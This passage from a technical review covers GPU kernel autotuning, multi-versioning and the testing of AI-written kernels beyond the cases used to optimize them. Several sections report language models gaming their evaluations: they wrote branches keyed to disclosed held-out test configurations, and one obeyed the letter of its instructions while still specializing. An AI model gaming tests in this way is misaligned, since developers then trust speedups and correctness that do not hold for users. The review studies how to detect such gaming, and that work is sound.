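Clustering and the decision tree took less than a second. The autotuner took several hundred seconds but found better sets of four and ten kernels. Clustering sometimes chose kernels slower than CLBlast's on particular shapes, which did not happen with the autotuner.

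Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020) use a simpler method in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*. They start with the best single version and repeatedly add the one that improves the set most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible average score on the measured cases. In the example above, it would choose A first and miss the perfect pair, but it is easy to run and shows how much each added version helps.

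With ten versions for each GPU, Hochgraf and Pai kept running time within 1.1 times the oracle's on all five GPUs. When the GPUs shared the same ten versions, running time was at most 1.2 times the oracle's on four of the five. Ten versions need little storage, since the average compiled kernel took 7 to 22 KB, depending on the GPU. Compiling every possible setting in advance would take more than nine days and gigabytes of storage.

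The right set of versions also depends on its purpose. For a group of computers sharing a large number of tasks, Hochgraf and Pai scored sets by tasks finished per hour, which gives more weight to fast GPUs. Five versions chosen this way finished 11% more tasks than CLBlast's five.

All these results assume that the program always picks the fastest version in the set. Real selection rules make mistakes, so the results are upper limits on what a program with the same kernels could achieve.

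A harder test used GPUs that had played no part in choosing the versions. Hochgraf and Pai chose versions from CLBlast's public timings for 71 GPUs and ran them on their own five. For comparison, they also chose versions using the timings from those five. These are the average slowdowns over oracle:

| Number of versions | The five GPUs unseen | The five GPUs known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.57 | 1.23 |
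| 15 | 1.33 | 1.09 |

The public data has only one matrix size per GPU, so the versions in the middle column were tested on new matrix sizes as well as new hardware. The difference between the columns therefore overstates the effect of new hardware alone.

Using more GPUs in the search helped. When Hochgraf and Pai used only 5 of the 71, about 20% of the test cases had a slowdown of 1.25 or less. With all 71, the share rose to 50% for five versions and 64% for fifteen. The fifteen versions did slightly better overall than CLBlast's five, even though CLBlast had tuned each of its five on one of the test GPUs. Data from many other devices can thus partly make up for not having the user's device.

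Hochgraf and Pai acknowledge that their method gives no clear way to decide which version to run on an input or device that nobody has timed, so a program that uses their kernels still needs a selection rule.

### Learning which version to run

A rule for matrix multiplication can read M, N and K at almost no cost. For other programs, the property that matters may be expensive to measure. The best way to sort a list, for example, depends on how nearly sorted it already is. Ding, Ansel and colleagues (2015), in *Autotuning Algorithmic Choice for Input Sensitivity*, developed a two-level method for such programs:

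1. Measure several properties of each training input, each at three levels of precision and cost.
2. Group similar inputs into 100 clusters and autotune the program for the center of each cluster, which produces 100 versions.
3. Run every version on every training input and label the input with the version that was fastest, among those that were accurate enough.
4. Train many selection rules that use different properties, and keep the rule with the lowest total running time, including the time to measure the properties.

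An older one-level method stops after the second step and gives each new input the version for the nearest cluster. Ding and colleagues compared both methods on six programs, two of them with both real and synthetic data. The table shows speedups over the best single version, with the cost of measuring the input included except in the last column:

| Program | Perfect choice | Two-level rule | One-level rule | One-level rule, measuring cost ignored |
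|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, real data | 5.10 | 2.91 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Sorting, synthetic data | 6.62 | 3.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Grouping points, real data | 3.70 | 2.37 | 0.095 | 3.09 |
| Grouping points, synthetic data | 1.67 | 1.18 | 0.034 | 1.15 |
| Bin packing | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Compressing a matrix | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Poisson equation | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
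| Helmholtz equation | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In the worst case, the one-level rule made the program 29 times slower than a single version. Nearly all of that loss came from measuring the input. Without the measuring time, the versions the rule picked would have given a speedup of 1.15. On synthetic lists, measuring took almost no time, but the rule still made sorting 4.5 times slower because it used the same version for similar lists, many of which needed different ones. When Ding and colleagues regrouped the inputs of the point-grouping program by their running times, 73% of them changed groups.

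For the last four programs, even a perfect choice gains only 10% to 16%, so a developer could reasonably ship one version. The possible gain is much larger for sorting, but the two-level rule achieves less than half of the possible speedup on synthetic lists.

Ding and colleagues conclude that 10 to 30 versions are enough for their programs. They support this with tests on random subsets of the 100 versions and with a simple model. If one version is best for a share p of all inputs, k randomly chosen inputs all miss that region with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of inputs left without their best version is then

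p(1 − p)^k,

which is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). For ten versions the maximum is 3.5%, and for 30 it is 1.2%.

These figures apply to a single region, and losses from several regions add up. If there are eleven equally large regions, ten random choices leave on average 39% of the inputs without their best version. The number of versions a program needs therefore depends on how many regions it has. Finding 100 versions took between two hours and 2.7 days per program, so it is practical for a developer to start with too many and drop those that add little.

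### A version for every case

A program can also predict the best setting for each input instead of storing a few versions. *Input-Aware Auto-Tuning of Compute-Bound HPC Kernels* (Tillet and Cox, 2017) presents ISAAC, which does this for matrix multiplication and convolution on NVIDIA GPUs. For matrix multiplication, ISAAC describes each run by six properties of the input (M, N, K, the data type and the storage order of each matrix) and ten tuning parameters. It times random combinations and trains a small neural network to predict speed from all 16 values. For a given input, the six properties are fixed, and ISAAC searches for the tuning parameters with the highest predicted speed.

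Most random combinations of values cannot run because they need too many registers or too much fast memory. When Tillet gave every value the same probability, only 0.1% of combinations were valid. ISAAC first learns which values are common in valid combinations and samples those more often, which raised the share to 20%. It could then time 50,000 valid kernels in less than two hours.

ISAAC was up to three times as fast as NVIDIA's own libraries. Tillet explains that such libraries choose from a set of fast kernels using handwritten rules, which can leave "performance holes" where no kernel fits the input well. A hole is likely when a matrix product has a small output and a very large K. For example, a 256×256 output has only four 128×128 tiles, so most processors sit idle. ISAAC can divide the sum over K among many blocks of threads and then add their partial results.

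Each GPU model needs its own measurements and its own network. The program must also compile the code with the predicted setting before running it, and Hochgraf and Pai point out that earlier work on predicting settings ignored this delay.

*CUDA-L2* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025) went further and used a language model to write a separate kernel for each of 1,000 shapes. M, N and K each take one of ten values between 64 and 16,384. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding it for fast kernels. They optimized and tested the kernels only on the A100.

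When the new kernels ran without pauses between them, they were on average 19.2% faster than cuBLAS with the better of two storage orders. They were 11.4% faster than the strongest alternative, which times up to 100 of NVIDIA's kernels for each shape and keeps the best. The gain was around 40% for the smallest problems and close to zero for the largest. On 207 of the 1,000 shapes, the new kernel was no faster than that alternative. Choosing the faster of the two for each shape raised the average gain from 11.4% to 13.2%, so it is worth timing even a kernel made for one shape against the library's.

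In one example of such narrow specialization, for M = 8192, N = 512 and K = 2048, the model chose tiles with 160 rows, although 8,192 is not a multiple of 160. It padded the matrix to 8,320 rows, which adds 1.6% more work. For one storage order, the kernel was 15.2% faster than NVIDIA's best, while tiles of 128 rows gave a gain of 0.4%. Su and colleagues do not give the tile's width, but if it is 128, the kernel may be faster because it needs fewer rounds. The A100's 108 processors can finish the 208 taller tiles in two rounds but need three for the 256 tiles of 128 rows.

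For shapes outside the list, CUDA-L2 suggests padding the matrices with zeros to the next larger listed shape or requesting a new kernel. Padding can add far more time than the specialized kernel saves. If M, N and K are all 4,097, padding each to 8,192, the next listed size, requires about eight times as much arithmetic. If only M is off the list, at 1,100 rows, padding it to 2,048 still adds 86%. An ordinary library kernel will usually be faster in such cases. A version per shape therefore suits a model whose dimensions are all on the list, but not prompts of arbitrary length.

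### Retuning when the case changes

Retuning avoids the need to predict future cases, but the user has to wait for it. Hochgraf and Pai measured how long CLBlast takes to compile one new setting for matrix multiplication. The last column shows how many runs it takes to recover that time if the new setting saves 20% of each run:

| GPU | Median run | Median compilation | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
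| Quadro | 0.89 ms | 792 ms | about 4,450 |
| Vega | 1.92 ms | 266 ms | about 690 |
| HD500 | 39.5 ms | 736 ms | about 93 |
| Iris Pro | 19.5 ms | 201 ms | about 52 |
| Mali | 95.0 ms | 683 ms | about 36 |

These numbers apply only when the setting to compile is already known. If the program has to compile 50 settings on the Quadro to find a good one, it needs more than 220,000 runs to break even. Retuning therefore makes sense for a simulation that uses the same grid for days, but not for a service where every request has a different size.

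The developer also has to decide what counts as a new case, which in Triton means choosing the arguments that go into the "key". If the key includes the number of rows, a service that receives prompts of 1 to 4,096 tokens could run 4,096 searches. If the key omits it, the setting chosen for the first prompt is used for all the others. Rounding the number of rows up to a power of two limits the searches to 13, but the first prompt in each range then determines the setting for the whole range. It is therefore better to tune in advance on several lengths from each range.

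Earlier tuning results can make retuning much faster. Randall, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer-Learning-Based Autotuning Using Gaussian Copula*, tested this on ten programs, nine of which ran on ordinary processors. They tried 200 settings for each of three input sizes and kept the fastest 30%. They then fitted a Gaussian copula to these fast settings. This is a statistical model of how often each parameter value occurs and how the parameters vary together. For a new input size, the model generates settings similar to the fast ones, adjusted for the size.

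For a chain of three matrix multiplications on inputs larger than any in the earlier data, the first setting chosen using that data was 27.1 times as fast as the default, and the best of 30 was 33.4 times as fast. A standard search without the earlier data reached 20.6 times in the same number of trials. But across three new sizes for each of the ten programs, none of the three methods tested found a setting more than 5% faster than the default in 13 of the 30 cases. For one program, every method's best setting was slower than the default at all three sizes. A retuning system should therefore always include the current setting among the candidates.

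The copula can also rule out the best setting for a new size, because it can't generate values that never appeared among the top results from earlier sizes. When Randall and colleagues kept the top 30% of results for one program, the copula could generate 82% of all possible settings, but only 7% when they kept the top 20%.

*Using hardware performance counters to speed up autotuning convergence on GPUs* (Filipovič, Hozzová and colleagues, 2021) describes a tuner that learns, on one GPU, how settings affect the number of calculations and memory reads. These effects are much more stable across GPUs and inputs than the effects on running time. On another GPU or input, the tuner runs a setting, reads the hardware's counters to find which part of the GPU is limiting speed, and looks for settings that reduce the load on that part.

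One example is a kernel that calculates the electric potential around a molecule. For a grid of 256×256×256 points and 64 atoms, the best setting gives each thread 8 points. With 25×25×25 points and 4,096 atoms, the kernel takes 394 microseconds with that setting. The counters show that the GPU is running too few threads, which suggests giving each thread fewer points. With 4 points per thread, the time falls to 260 microseconds, but with 2 it rises to 428 because the threads read from the cache too often. In tests on five kernels and four generations of GPU, the automatic version consistently needed fewer trials than random search.

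### How selection rules fail

The simplest rule for choosing a version is a size cutoff, but no cutoff is right for all five outputs in the tile example. If the cutoff lies between 1024 and 1408, the program uses large tiles at 1536 and takes 28% longer than necessary. A rule that calculates the number of rounds from the output size and the number of processors would choose correctly every time and would adapt to another GPU.

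More versions also make overfitting easier. Balcan and colleagues prove that for N training cases and κ versions, the difference between a rule's average score on those cases and its true score can be as large as roughly

√((d + κ) / N),

where d measures how complex the selection rule can be. The error can therefore be large even with a very simple rule, if there are many versions. The reason is that each version is fitted to only some of the cases. If 16 versions share 64 cases equally, the search chooses each one on the basis of only four, and selection bias is much larger with four cases than with 64.

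Balcan and colleagues also tested this with CPLEX, a commercial optimization solver, using simulated auctions. They trained a separate model for each version to predict how much work a problem would take, and the rule picked the version with the lowest prediction. With 200,000 training problems, results on new problems kept improving up to ten versions, the most they tried with that much data. With much smaller training sets, adding versions eventually made results on new problems worse. The same should apply to GPU kernels, since each added version gives the rule another prediction that may be too low.

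Separate models do make versions easier to add and remove. According to *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), a developer who adds a version has to train only that version's model, and can remove a version by deleting its model. The developer should still retest the whole rule on held-out cases, because it may now choose the new version for inputs that an older one handles better.

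Some inputs will match none of the specialized versions. For such inputs, GPT-5.5's Fourier transform fell back on code much slower than the original. A safer fallback is the original code or the best single version from a search across all the cases. Unmatched inputs then run about as fast as they would have without multi-versioning. After release, developers can count how often the fallback runs.

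Each version also needs its own correctness tests, with inputs on both sides of every boundary in the rule. A fault in a version that the rule rarely picks can go unnoticed for a long time, as one did in Gemini's code for the second prime. Even versions that differ only in their settings need these tests. Hochgraf and Pai had to discard some of CLBlast's settings, which are supposed to change only the speed, because the kernels returned wrong results.

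## Testing a result beyond the cases that shaped it

After optimizing a kernel, a developer needs to check whether the speedup also appears on fresh cases of the kind used in the search, and whether the kernel stays fast and correct on other kinds of cases, such as larger inputs, unevenly distributed data or another GPU. Held-out configurations drawn at random from the same source as the search cases are enough only for the first check. The second requires an *extrapolation test*, which measures the kernel on cases that this source would never have produced.

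Adding random test cases from the same source makes the performance estimate for that source more precise, but the estimate still doesn't extend to other sources, because the new cases share every property that the source holds constant. All the measured configurations for the sumcheck kernel had d = 2, so a thousand new sizes from the same source would all have run on Opus's fast path. FunSearch's Weibull rule did well on new packing problems from its own distribution but came last on every data set of a wider benchmark.

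*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing with more random inputs from the same distribution can add little. The study tested 838 AI-written CUDA kernels that other teams had released, and 548 passed a check with five random inputs. A check of those 548 with 32 random inputs from the same distribution exposed disagreements with PyTorch in only 3 of them. Another set of 32 inputs, which included zeros, extreme magnitudes and unusual values at the edges of the arrays, exposed disagreements in 132 of them.

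Some of these disagreements are more serious than others. One kernel overwrites the negative numbers in its input, which could break a program that uses the input again. Another adds 10⁻¹² before dividing by the length of a vector, which matters only when the numbers are extremely small. The shapes stayed the same, so the experiment tests different kinds of values but not different sizes.

### Designing the test

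Before the search starts, the developer should set aside a whole block of test cases. For the language-model layer discussed earlier, the search could use 1 to 1,000 rows, leaving everything above 2,000 rows for the test. Holding back 384 rows while searching on 512 would be a much easier test, because both sizes belong to the same regime. For data and hardware, the block might be every case with uneven data, or every case on one GPU.

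If the shipped version has to be tuned on all the cases, the developer can first repeat the search several times, leaving out a different block of cases each time. This tests how well the search method extrapolates, but it doesn't test the final kernel, and each block requires another search.

Within a block, the most informative sizes are those that don't fit the algorithm's structure evenly. One of Gallego's tasks builds a Merkle tree, in which every node holds a hash of its children. The held-out tree has 2¹⁹ leaves and up to four children per node. Since 2¹⁹ is not a power of four, the top node has only two children, and the kernel must fill the other two places with zeros. A tree with 2²⁰ leaves, which is a power of four, would not have run the code that adds these zeros.

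A probe that changes several properties at once can expose more problems but doesn't show which change caused them. The held-out configuration for sumcheck changed both d and the number system. When the kernel from the second Opus run lost its speedup there, Gallego examined the two changes separately. The kernel was 3.7 to 11 times as fast as the seed with the number system used in the search, but only 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast with the held-out one, so the change in number system caused the loss.

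The test has to time the original code on the same cases. Otherwise, a kernel that takes twice as long on a held-out grid may have lost its advantage, or the grid may need twice as much work. Noise limits how small a slowdown this comparison can detect. Gallego took the median of ten timed runs after three warm-up runs, did this three times and kept the middle result. For three of the four kernels checked, the score then varied by 0.1% to 0.6% between measurements, so a 5% slowdown would be detectable. The fourth finishes in about a millisecond or less, and its score varied by about 10%, which would hide a 5% slowdown.

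The test report should give the speedup for every case and point out the lowest. Nine speedups of 2.0 and one of 0.23 have a geometric mean of 1.61, which looks like a success even though one case takes more than four times as long as before.

### AgentKernelArena's procedure

AgentKernelArena's test on unseen shapes follows much of this procedure. For each task, a language model reads the original kernel and its tests and writes eight new configurations. They come from six categories:

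- boundary cases, such as a batch of one or a dimension equal to the block size
- scale-up, with the main dimension at least two to four times as large
- scale-down, with smaller dimensions by a similar factor
- alignment stress, with awkward sizes such as 37, 131 and 4,003
- asymmetric shapes, such as 1 × 65,536
- realistic shapes from transformer models

The harness runs the original and the optimized kernel on the same new shapes. There are four possible outcomes: both pass, both fail, only the original passes (a regression), or only the optimized kernel passes (an improvement). *Conditional correctness* is the share of cases that the optimized kernel gets right among those that the original gets right. It excludes inputs that the original was never able to handle. For kernels where both versions pass, Younesian and colleagues also calculate the generalization gap,

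(mean speedup on seen shapes − mean speedup on unseen shapes) / mean speedup on seen shapes.

A gap of 0 means that the average speedup carried over completely, and a negative gap means that it grew.

Take an invented kernel that processes a table of rows and channels and, like one of the kernels described earlier, reserves space for only 32 channels. Its mean speedup during the search was 4.0. The eight probes give these results:

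| Category | Rows × channels | Original | Optimized | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1 × 32 | correct | correct | 3.6 |
| Boundary | 4,096 × 1 | correct | correct | 3.4 |
| Scale-up | 16,384 × 32 | correct | correct | 6.2 |
| Scale-up | 4,096 × 128 | correct | error | none |
| Scale-down | 1,024 × 8 | correct | correct | 4.0 |
| Alignment stress | 4,003 × 37 | correct | error | none |
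| Asymmetric | 1 × 65,536 | error | error | none |
| Realistic | 8,192 × 24 | correct | correct | 0.8 |

The original is correct on seven shapes and the optimized kernel on five of those, so conditional correctness is 5/7, or 71%. The five speedups average 3.6, which gives a gap of (4.0 − 3.6)/4.0 = 10%. This gap is misleadingly small because it leaves out the two errors, and because the large speedup on 16,384 rows offsets the slowdown on the realistic shape in the average.

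The example classifies each shape separately, whereas Younesian and colleagues assign one outcome to each task. With one label per task, the whole task could be labeled "both fail" because of the 1 × 65,536 shape, which would hide the two regressions.

Testing awkward sizes exposed a failure that ordinary sizes would have missed. One kernel counts how many tokens a model sends to each of its experts (subnetworks that handle different tokens). An agent rewrote it with a Triton function that works only if the number of bins is a power of two. Every shape the agent could see met this condition, so the failure appeared only when the kernel was tested on an unseen shape that didn't. The six categories cover only shapes, so data types need separate tests. In another task, an agent's kernel passed the tests with 16-bit numbers but failed those with 8-bit numbers.

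Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the probes and was also one of the models the benchmark tested. A model may overlook the same cases when writing probes as when writing kernels, so adding shapes from production records makes sense.

The test is also optional. According to AMD's documentation for it, *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026), users start the test by hand after a run has finished. A speedup from an ordinary run therefore doesn't mean anyone has tried the kernel on unseen shapes. The software keeps the generated shapes out of the public code repository so they stay private.

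### How many probes are enough

If a share p of deployed cases has regressed, n independent random probes from those cases miss the problem with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When 5% of cases regress, eight probes miss them all 66% of the time. It takes 59 probes to reduce that chance to 5%. For other numbers, the chance of missing the problem is:

| Deployed cases that regress | 1 probe | 8 probes | 59 probes | 299 probes |
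|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 95% | 66% | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

The formula also implies that if all n probes pass, the share of bad cases is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For small n the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so eight passing probes are still compatible with regressions in up to 31% of cases.

Well-chosen probes can find problems much more reliably than random ones. Suppose the deployed cases fall into eight regimes and the kernel is slow throughout one of them, which makes up 5% of use. One probe in each regime is certain to find the problem, whereas eight random probes would probably miss it. If the kernel is slow in only half of that regime, the targeted probes' chance of finding the problem falls to 50%, and a regime that the developer hasn't identified may get no probe. Targeted probes also can't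 show how often users will meet a problem, because they aren't distributed like real use, so a thorough test includes random probes as well.

With many probes, some apparent slowdowns will be noise. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 59 probes produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. The developer should time any slow case again before looking for a cause.

### Gallego's six rules

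Gallego draws six rules for held-out tests from the Metal experiment. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. Check whether the task description reveals the test. All three accidental disclosures led at least one model to write a branch for the held-out configuration, although their effect on held-out speed is uncertain.

2. Don't rely on probes that a model can guess, such as the standard 32-byte hash width that GPT-5.5 supplied unprompted. Gallego's bound on named branches also supports this rule. For sizes, Gallego recommends numbers off the usual grid and credits two detections to the fact that 1,536 and 192 are not powers of two. This probably overstates the effect in one case, since the magnetism kernel tests for widths of 256, 1,024 and 2,048, and a probe at 512 would have missed all three branches as well.

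3. Don't expect instructions to prevent specialization. Opus's sumcheck kernel obeyed the letter of its instructions and still branched on d, so such a rule can fail. This doesn't show that the rule had no effect, because there was no comparison run without it.

4. Scan the code for branches on test values, and know what the scan will miss. A text search is cheap and finds explicit branches before anyone runs a held-out test. It would not have found the multiplication kernel that ran out of registers or the wrong constant in Gemini's table lookup.

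5. Measure held-out speed as well as correctness. This rule has the clearest support. In nine of the failed wins, the model had tuned one case and neglected another. All nine kernels gave correct answers on the held-out configuration, and eight of them were slower than the seed, so a correctness test would have approved every one.

6. Report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate. The 30% in the Metal experiment treats two harmless hardware limits as failures and four branches for disclosed tests as successes. The two auditing models agreed on whether a kernel's result was harmless in 18 of 21 cases, more often than on the exact cause.

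### Searching for bad cases

A fixed set of probes covers only the problems that its author thought of. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for inputs on which an AI-evolved program does worse than the human-written program it replaced. The new program does worse if it crashes or returns an invalid result where the old one works, exceeds the old one's running time or memory use by more than a set factor, or produces a worse solution.

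The search has four steps:

1. The tool reads the code that scored the programs and extracts numbers and default values. A language model then works out the valid range of each parameter and any constraints between them, such as that a model has to fit on one GPU. To check these rules, the tool runs sample inputs on the old program.
2. Four AI agents, one for each kind of weakness, modify earlier inputs to make the new program do worse. Zhou and colleagues split the work because a single agent that had found one crash kept proposing similar ones.
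3. The tool runs the new program on each input and counts how often every line executes. It skips inputs that repeat a known pattern and runs the old program on the rest. For each pattern, it keeps the input with the largest difference between the two programs.
4. It groups the bad inputs by the function in the new program that did most of the work, and counts each group as one weakness.

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 programs that three evolution systems had written using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The programs were for five tasks, including database scheduling and placing models on GPUs. The tests found 49 weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 in correctness and 6 in solution quality.

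One of the crashes came from a program that sets how many copies of each expert in a language model to run. The original adds one copy at a time, always for the expert with the highest load per copy. The evolved version saves time by adding up to 20 copies at once from a list of the busiest experts. With 8 experts and 288 copies, the list has only 8 entries, and the program crashes when it reads a ninth. The shortcut can also make the result worse, because the program doesn't recalculate the loads after each copy.

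Random inputs were much less effective. Zhou and colleagues ran AICHILLES and four other methods for six hours each and repeated the comparison five times. AICHILLES found up to 12 weaknesses in running time on the database task, while none of the other methods found more than three on any task. The other methods also found no weaknesses in solution quality. Those weaknesses often appeared only when several parameters had particular values together. On the model-placement task, AICHILLES needed 2.4 hours of processor time and $8.95 of language-model use, so the method is affordable for a single program.

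The 49 weaknesses show that bad inputs exist, but not how often users would encounter them. Almost any program that favors one kind of input over another will be slower on some inputs. A weakness is a reason to reject the new program if the input is plausible and the slowdown is large. Which inputs count as valid depends partly on a language model's reading of the code, so someone who knows the application should check the inputs with the largest slowdowns. Timing those inputs again is also worthwhile, because a search for the largest slowdown favors inputs on which noise made the new program look slow.

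The team then put the tool inside the evolution loop of one system, AdaEvolve, using Opus 4.6. Any candidate with a weakness received a heavy penalty, and the model saw the input that exposed it. These are the final scores on four of the tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | Human program | Evolved without the checks | Evolved with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
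| Placing models on GPUs | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Reordering data for a language model | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Copying experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |

On the first task, a 50% gain shrank to 4%, and on the second the gain disappeared. On the fourth, however, the program scored higher with the checks. On the fifth, which involves the cost of moving data between clouds, the evolved program did not beat the human one under either condition.

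AICHILLES found no weaknesses in the programs evolved with the checks. This is weaker evidence than a clean result from an independent test, because the search had used the tool's findings to improve the programs, and reusing a test this way makes its results less reliable.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by describing the four kinds of weakness in the prompt. All five resulting programs still had at least one of these weaknesses, which supports Gallego's third rule.

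### Tests for wrong answers

Many benchmarks check a kernel's answers on a single input shape. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested nine small kernels, each with a planted bug modeled on mistakes that language models are known to make. All nine passed the usual kind of check. A test with varied shapes and a more precise reference caught all nine and raised no false alarms on 15 correct kernels. The results were the same on five types of GPU, with a tenth bug and another correct kernel added.

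The new test used a different error tolerance as well as different shapes, and both changes mattered. Some bugs, such as a missing factor of 0.5, cause errors at nearly every shape and had passed the usual test only because it allowed too large an error.

A bug in a softmax kernel can affect some input shapes and not others. Softmax turns a row of numbers into shares that add up to 1 by raising e to each number and dividing each result by the total. A kernel that handles four numbers at a time has one unused place when the row contains three. It should fill that place with minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total. If it uses 0 instead, it adds e⁰, or 1, so for a row of three zeros it returns 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3. When the row length is a multiple of four, there are no unused places and the answer is correct.

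To isolate the effect of the inputs, Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, held the error tolerances constant and compared seven ways of generating tests. Each one ran eight times on ten buggy kernels and 16 correct ones:

| Test inputs | Runs that exposed a bug | False alarms on correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values, including infinity | 99% | 94% |
| Ordinary values with 5% replaced by infinity, zero or "not a number" | 94% | 73% |
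| Small odd sizes only, such as 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 32-bit numbers only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 16-bit numbers only | 74% | 2% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Regular sizes only, such as 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |

The false alarms in the first two rows come mainly from the checker, which rejected any output that contained "not a number", even if the correct answer contained it too. Without that flaw, extreme values might be the best choice. Given the flaw, Sarkar recommends small odd sizes as the standard test. They exposed the two softmax bugs in 100% and 62% of runs, while the regular sizes never did.

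Small sizes are worse at exposing some bugs, however. One attention kernel fails to divide each score by √D, where D is the length of the vectors. This makes no difference when D is 1. Small sizes exposed the bug in two of eight runs, compared with four for mixed sizes. The totals also imply that small sizes exposed a bug in flash attention only once in eight runs. A test suite therefore needs ordinary large sizes as well.

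The percentages are shares of test runs, not of bugs, and the totals imply that tests at small sizes found each of the ten bugs at least once. When Li and colleagues tried eleven strategies on the same kernels, every strategy found every bug. The ten planted bugs are too few, and too easy to find with repeated tests, to show which strategy is best in practice. The same comparison supports Sarkar's concern about false alarms, since tests using one set of extreme values wrongly flagged 7 of the 16 correct kernels.

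Comparing outputs can't find every bug, whatever the inputs. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 code repositories and estimates that even an ideal comparison could have detected only 47. One of the remaining bugs is in a kernel that adds a small constant instead of subtracting it, and the resulting error is usually smaller than the rounding error that tests have to allow. Other kernels write to memory past the end of their output, which tests don't check, or read memory that happens to contain zeros during testing.

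Their tool runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers. If one kernel produces (x + y)² and the other x² + 2xy + y², algebra shows they agree for all values of x and y. The tool can't always determine whether two kernels agree, and it uses exact arithmetic, so it doesn't check for excessive rounding error. Each check covers only one launch configuration (a given number and arrangement of threads) and doesn't measure speed. The tool can replace many tests of different values, but the developer still has to time the kernel at other sizes.

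### Warning signs before a test

A developer can see some signs of brittle code before running a new case and use them to decide where to look first. The size of the speedup is not one of these signs, since on the table-lookup task GPT-5.5's correct kernel had an even larger speedup than Gemini's kernel with the wrong constant.

The best-supported warning sign is that an agent wrote the code from scratch. In AgentKernelArena, such code failed on unseen shapes much more often than code that started from a working version. This sign predicts errors better than slowdowns, because the from-scratch kernels that stayed correct often had a larger speedup over PyTorch on the unseen shapes than on the seen ones. Code that starts from a working version can still be slow on new configurations, as in the Metal experiment, where every kernel started that way.

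Branches on measured values explain several of the failures in that experiment, including the slow Fourier transform. But such a branch can be harmless if the model tunes every path, as Opus did in its hash function. Gallego audited the failures closely but not every successful kernel, so nobody knows how often such a branch is harmless. A useful next step is to run the code on a value that takes the other branch.

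A speedup that comes mostly from one case is another sign. The developer can check for this without new measurements by removing the case with the largest gain and recalculating the score. For Opus's magnetism kernel, this lowers the speedup from 1.13 to 0.96. Opus's kernel for the fluid simulation also gained most on the smallest grids, and its speedup fell from 1.46 to 0.97 on the held-out grid. Gains were similarly concentrated in the wave simulation and in Gemini's number-theoretic transform, where the cause was a hardware limit and the new kernel did no harm. With only these four examples, a concentrated gain is a reason to test larger cases but not to reject a kernel.

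A much longer program is a weaker sign of overfitting. For the task of placing models on GPUs, the human program has 45 lines. Zhou and colleagues found weaknesses in an evolved version with 456 lines, but also in one with only 66. Engram, the system that wrote the longest program, produced fewer weaknesses overall than the other two systems.

How the work grows with the input is more informative than the number of lines. The human program compares the GPUs once for each model it places. The 66-line version looks through all the other GPUs again for every GPU it considers, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of GPUs. The extra loop may add little time on a small test cluster, but with 100 GPUs, placing a model takes roughly 100 times as many steps.

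## Putting optimized code into use and catching regressions

Tests before release usually run one kernel at a time, on inputs the developer chose. In a deployed program, users send inputs with shapes that nobody planned for, and the kernel has to exchange data with other kernels. Engineers also replace the compiler, the libraries and eventually the GPU. Any of these differences can break or slow down a kernel that passed every test.

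### Combining AI-written kernels in whole models

*FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models, including language models, an image generator and an object detector, on realistic workloads and recorded the input shapes that reached each part. Five AI agents then tried to speed up 133 of these parts, from single operations to whole layers. The baseline was production code, such as the kernels in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. A kernel counted as a winner if it was correct on every measured case and, on average, at least as fast as the production code.

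The agents' kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as production code when measured one at a time, but they sped up whole models by a factor of at most 1.25. Part of this drop is unavoidable. If a kernel takes 20% of a model's running time, making it three times as fast speeds up the model by a factor of only 1.15.

Many kernels also failed when combined. The agents had optimized each layer separately from the smaller parts inside it. When the layers ran with the same agent's kernels for those parts, 26 of the 71 winning layers (37%) failed the correctness check. For mid-sized parts, such as an attention module, the figure was 29 of 246 (12%). Two kernels that are each within the allowed error can exceed it when they run together, or one can require a data layout that the other doesn't produce.

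The researchers then put each agent's winners into the full models, which gave 110 combinations of model and kernel set. With all the kernels in place, the model crashed in 72 of them and produced wrong output in another 15. The researchers removed kernels until the rest worked, but in 24 combinations they found no working subset within their limit on attempts. These are the reasons for the 245 removals:

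| Reason for removing the kernel | Removals |
|---|---|
| Crashed on shapes from the running model | 127 |
| Broke the compilation of the model | 84 |
| Ran but gave wrong output | 27 |
| Hung or could not be loaded | 7 |

The crashes are less surprising given how few shapes the agents' kernels had to handle in the benchmark. For each part, the benchmark uses at most five cases: the smallest, the median, the largest and the most frequent of the others. Half of the parts had no more than seven distinct cases, but some had thousands. Including the smallest and largest inputs was evidently not enough to prevent the crashes.

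Some agents' kernels were much more likely than others' to remain in the full models. Claude Code and another agent, KDA, both wrote kernels with Claude Opus 5, but KDA adds a planning step and has GPT-5.6 Sol review the code. In the full models, 93% of KDA's kernels remained, compared with 49% of Claude Code's. Review probably helps, although KDA's layers did no better in the earlier test. There, 6 of KDA's 17 layers failed, compared with 4 of Claude Code's 18.

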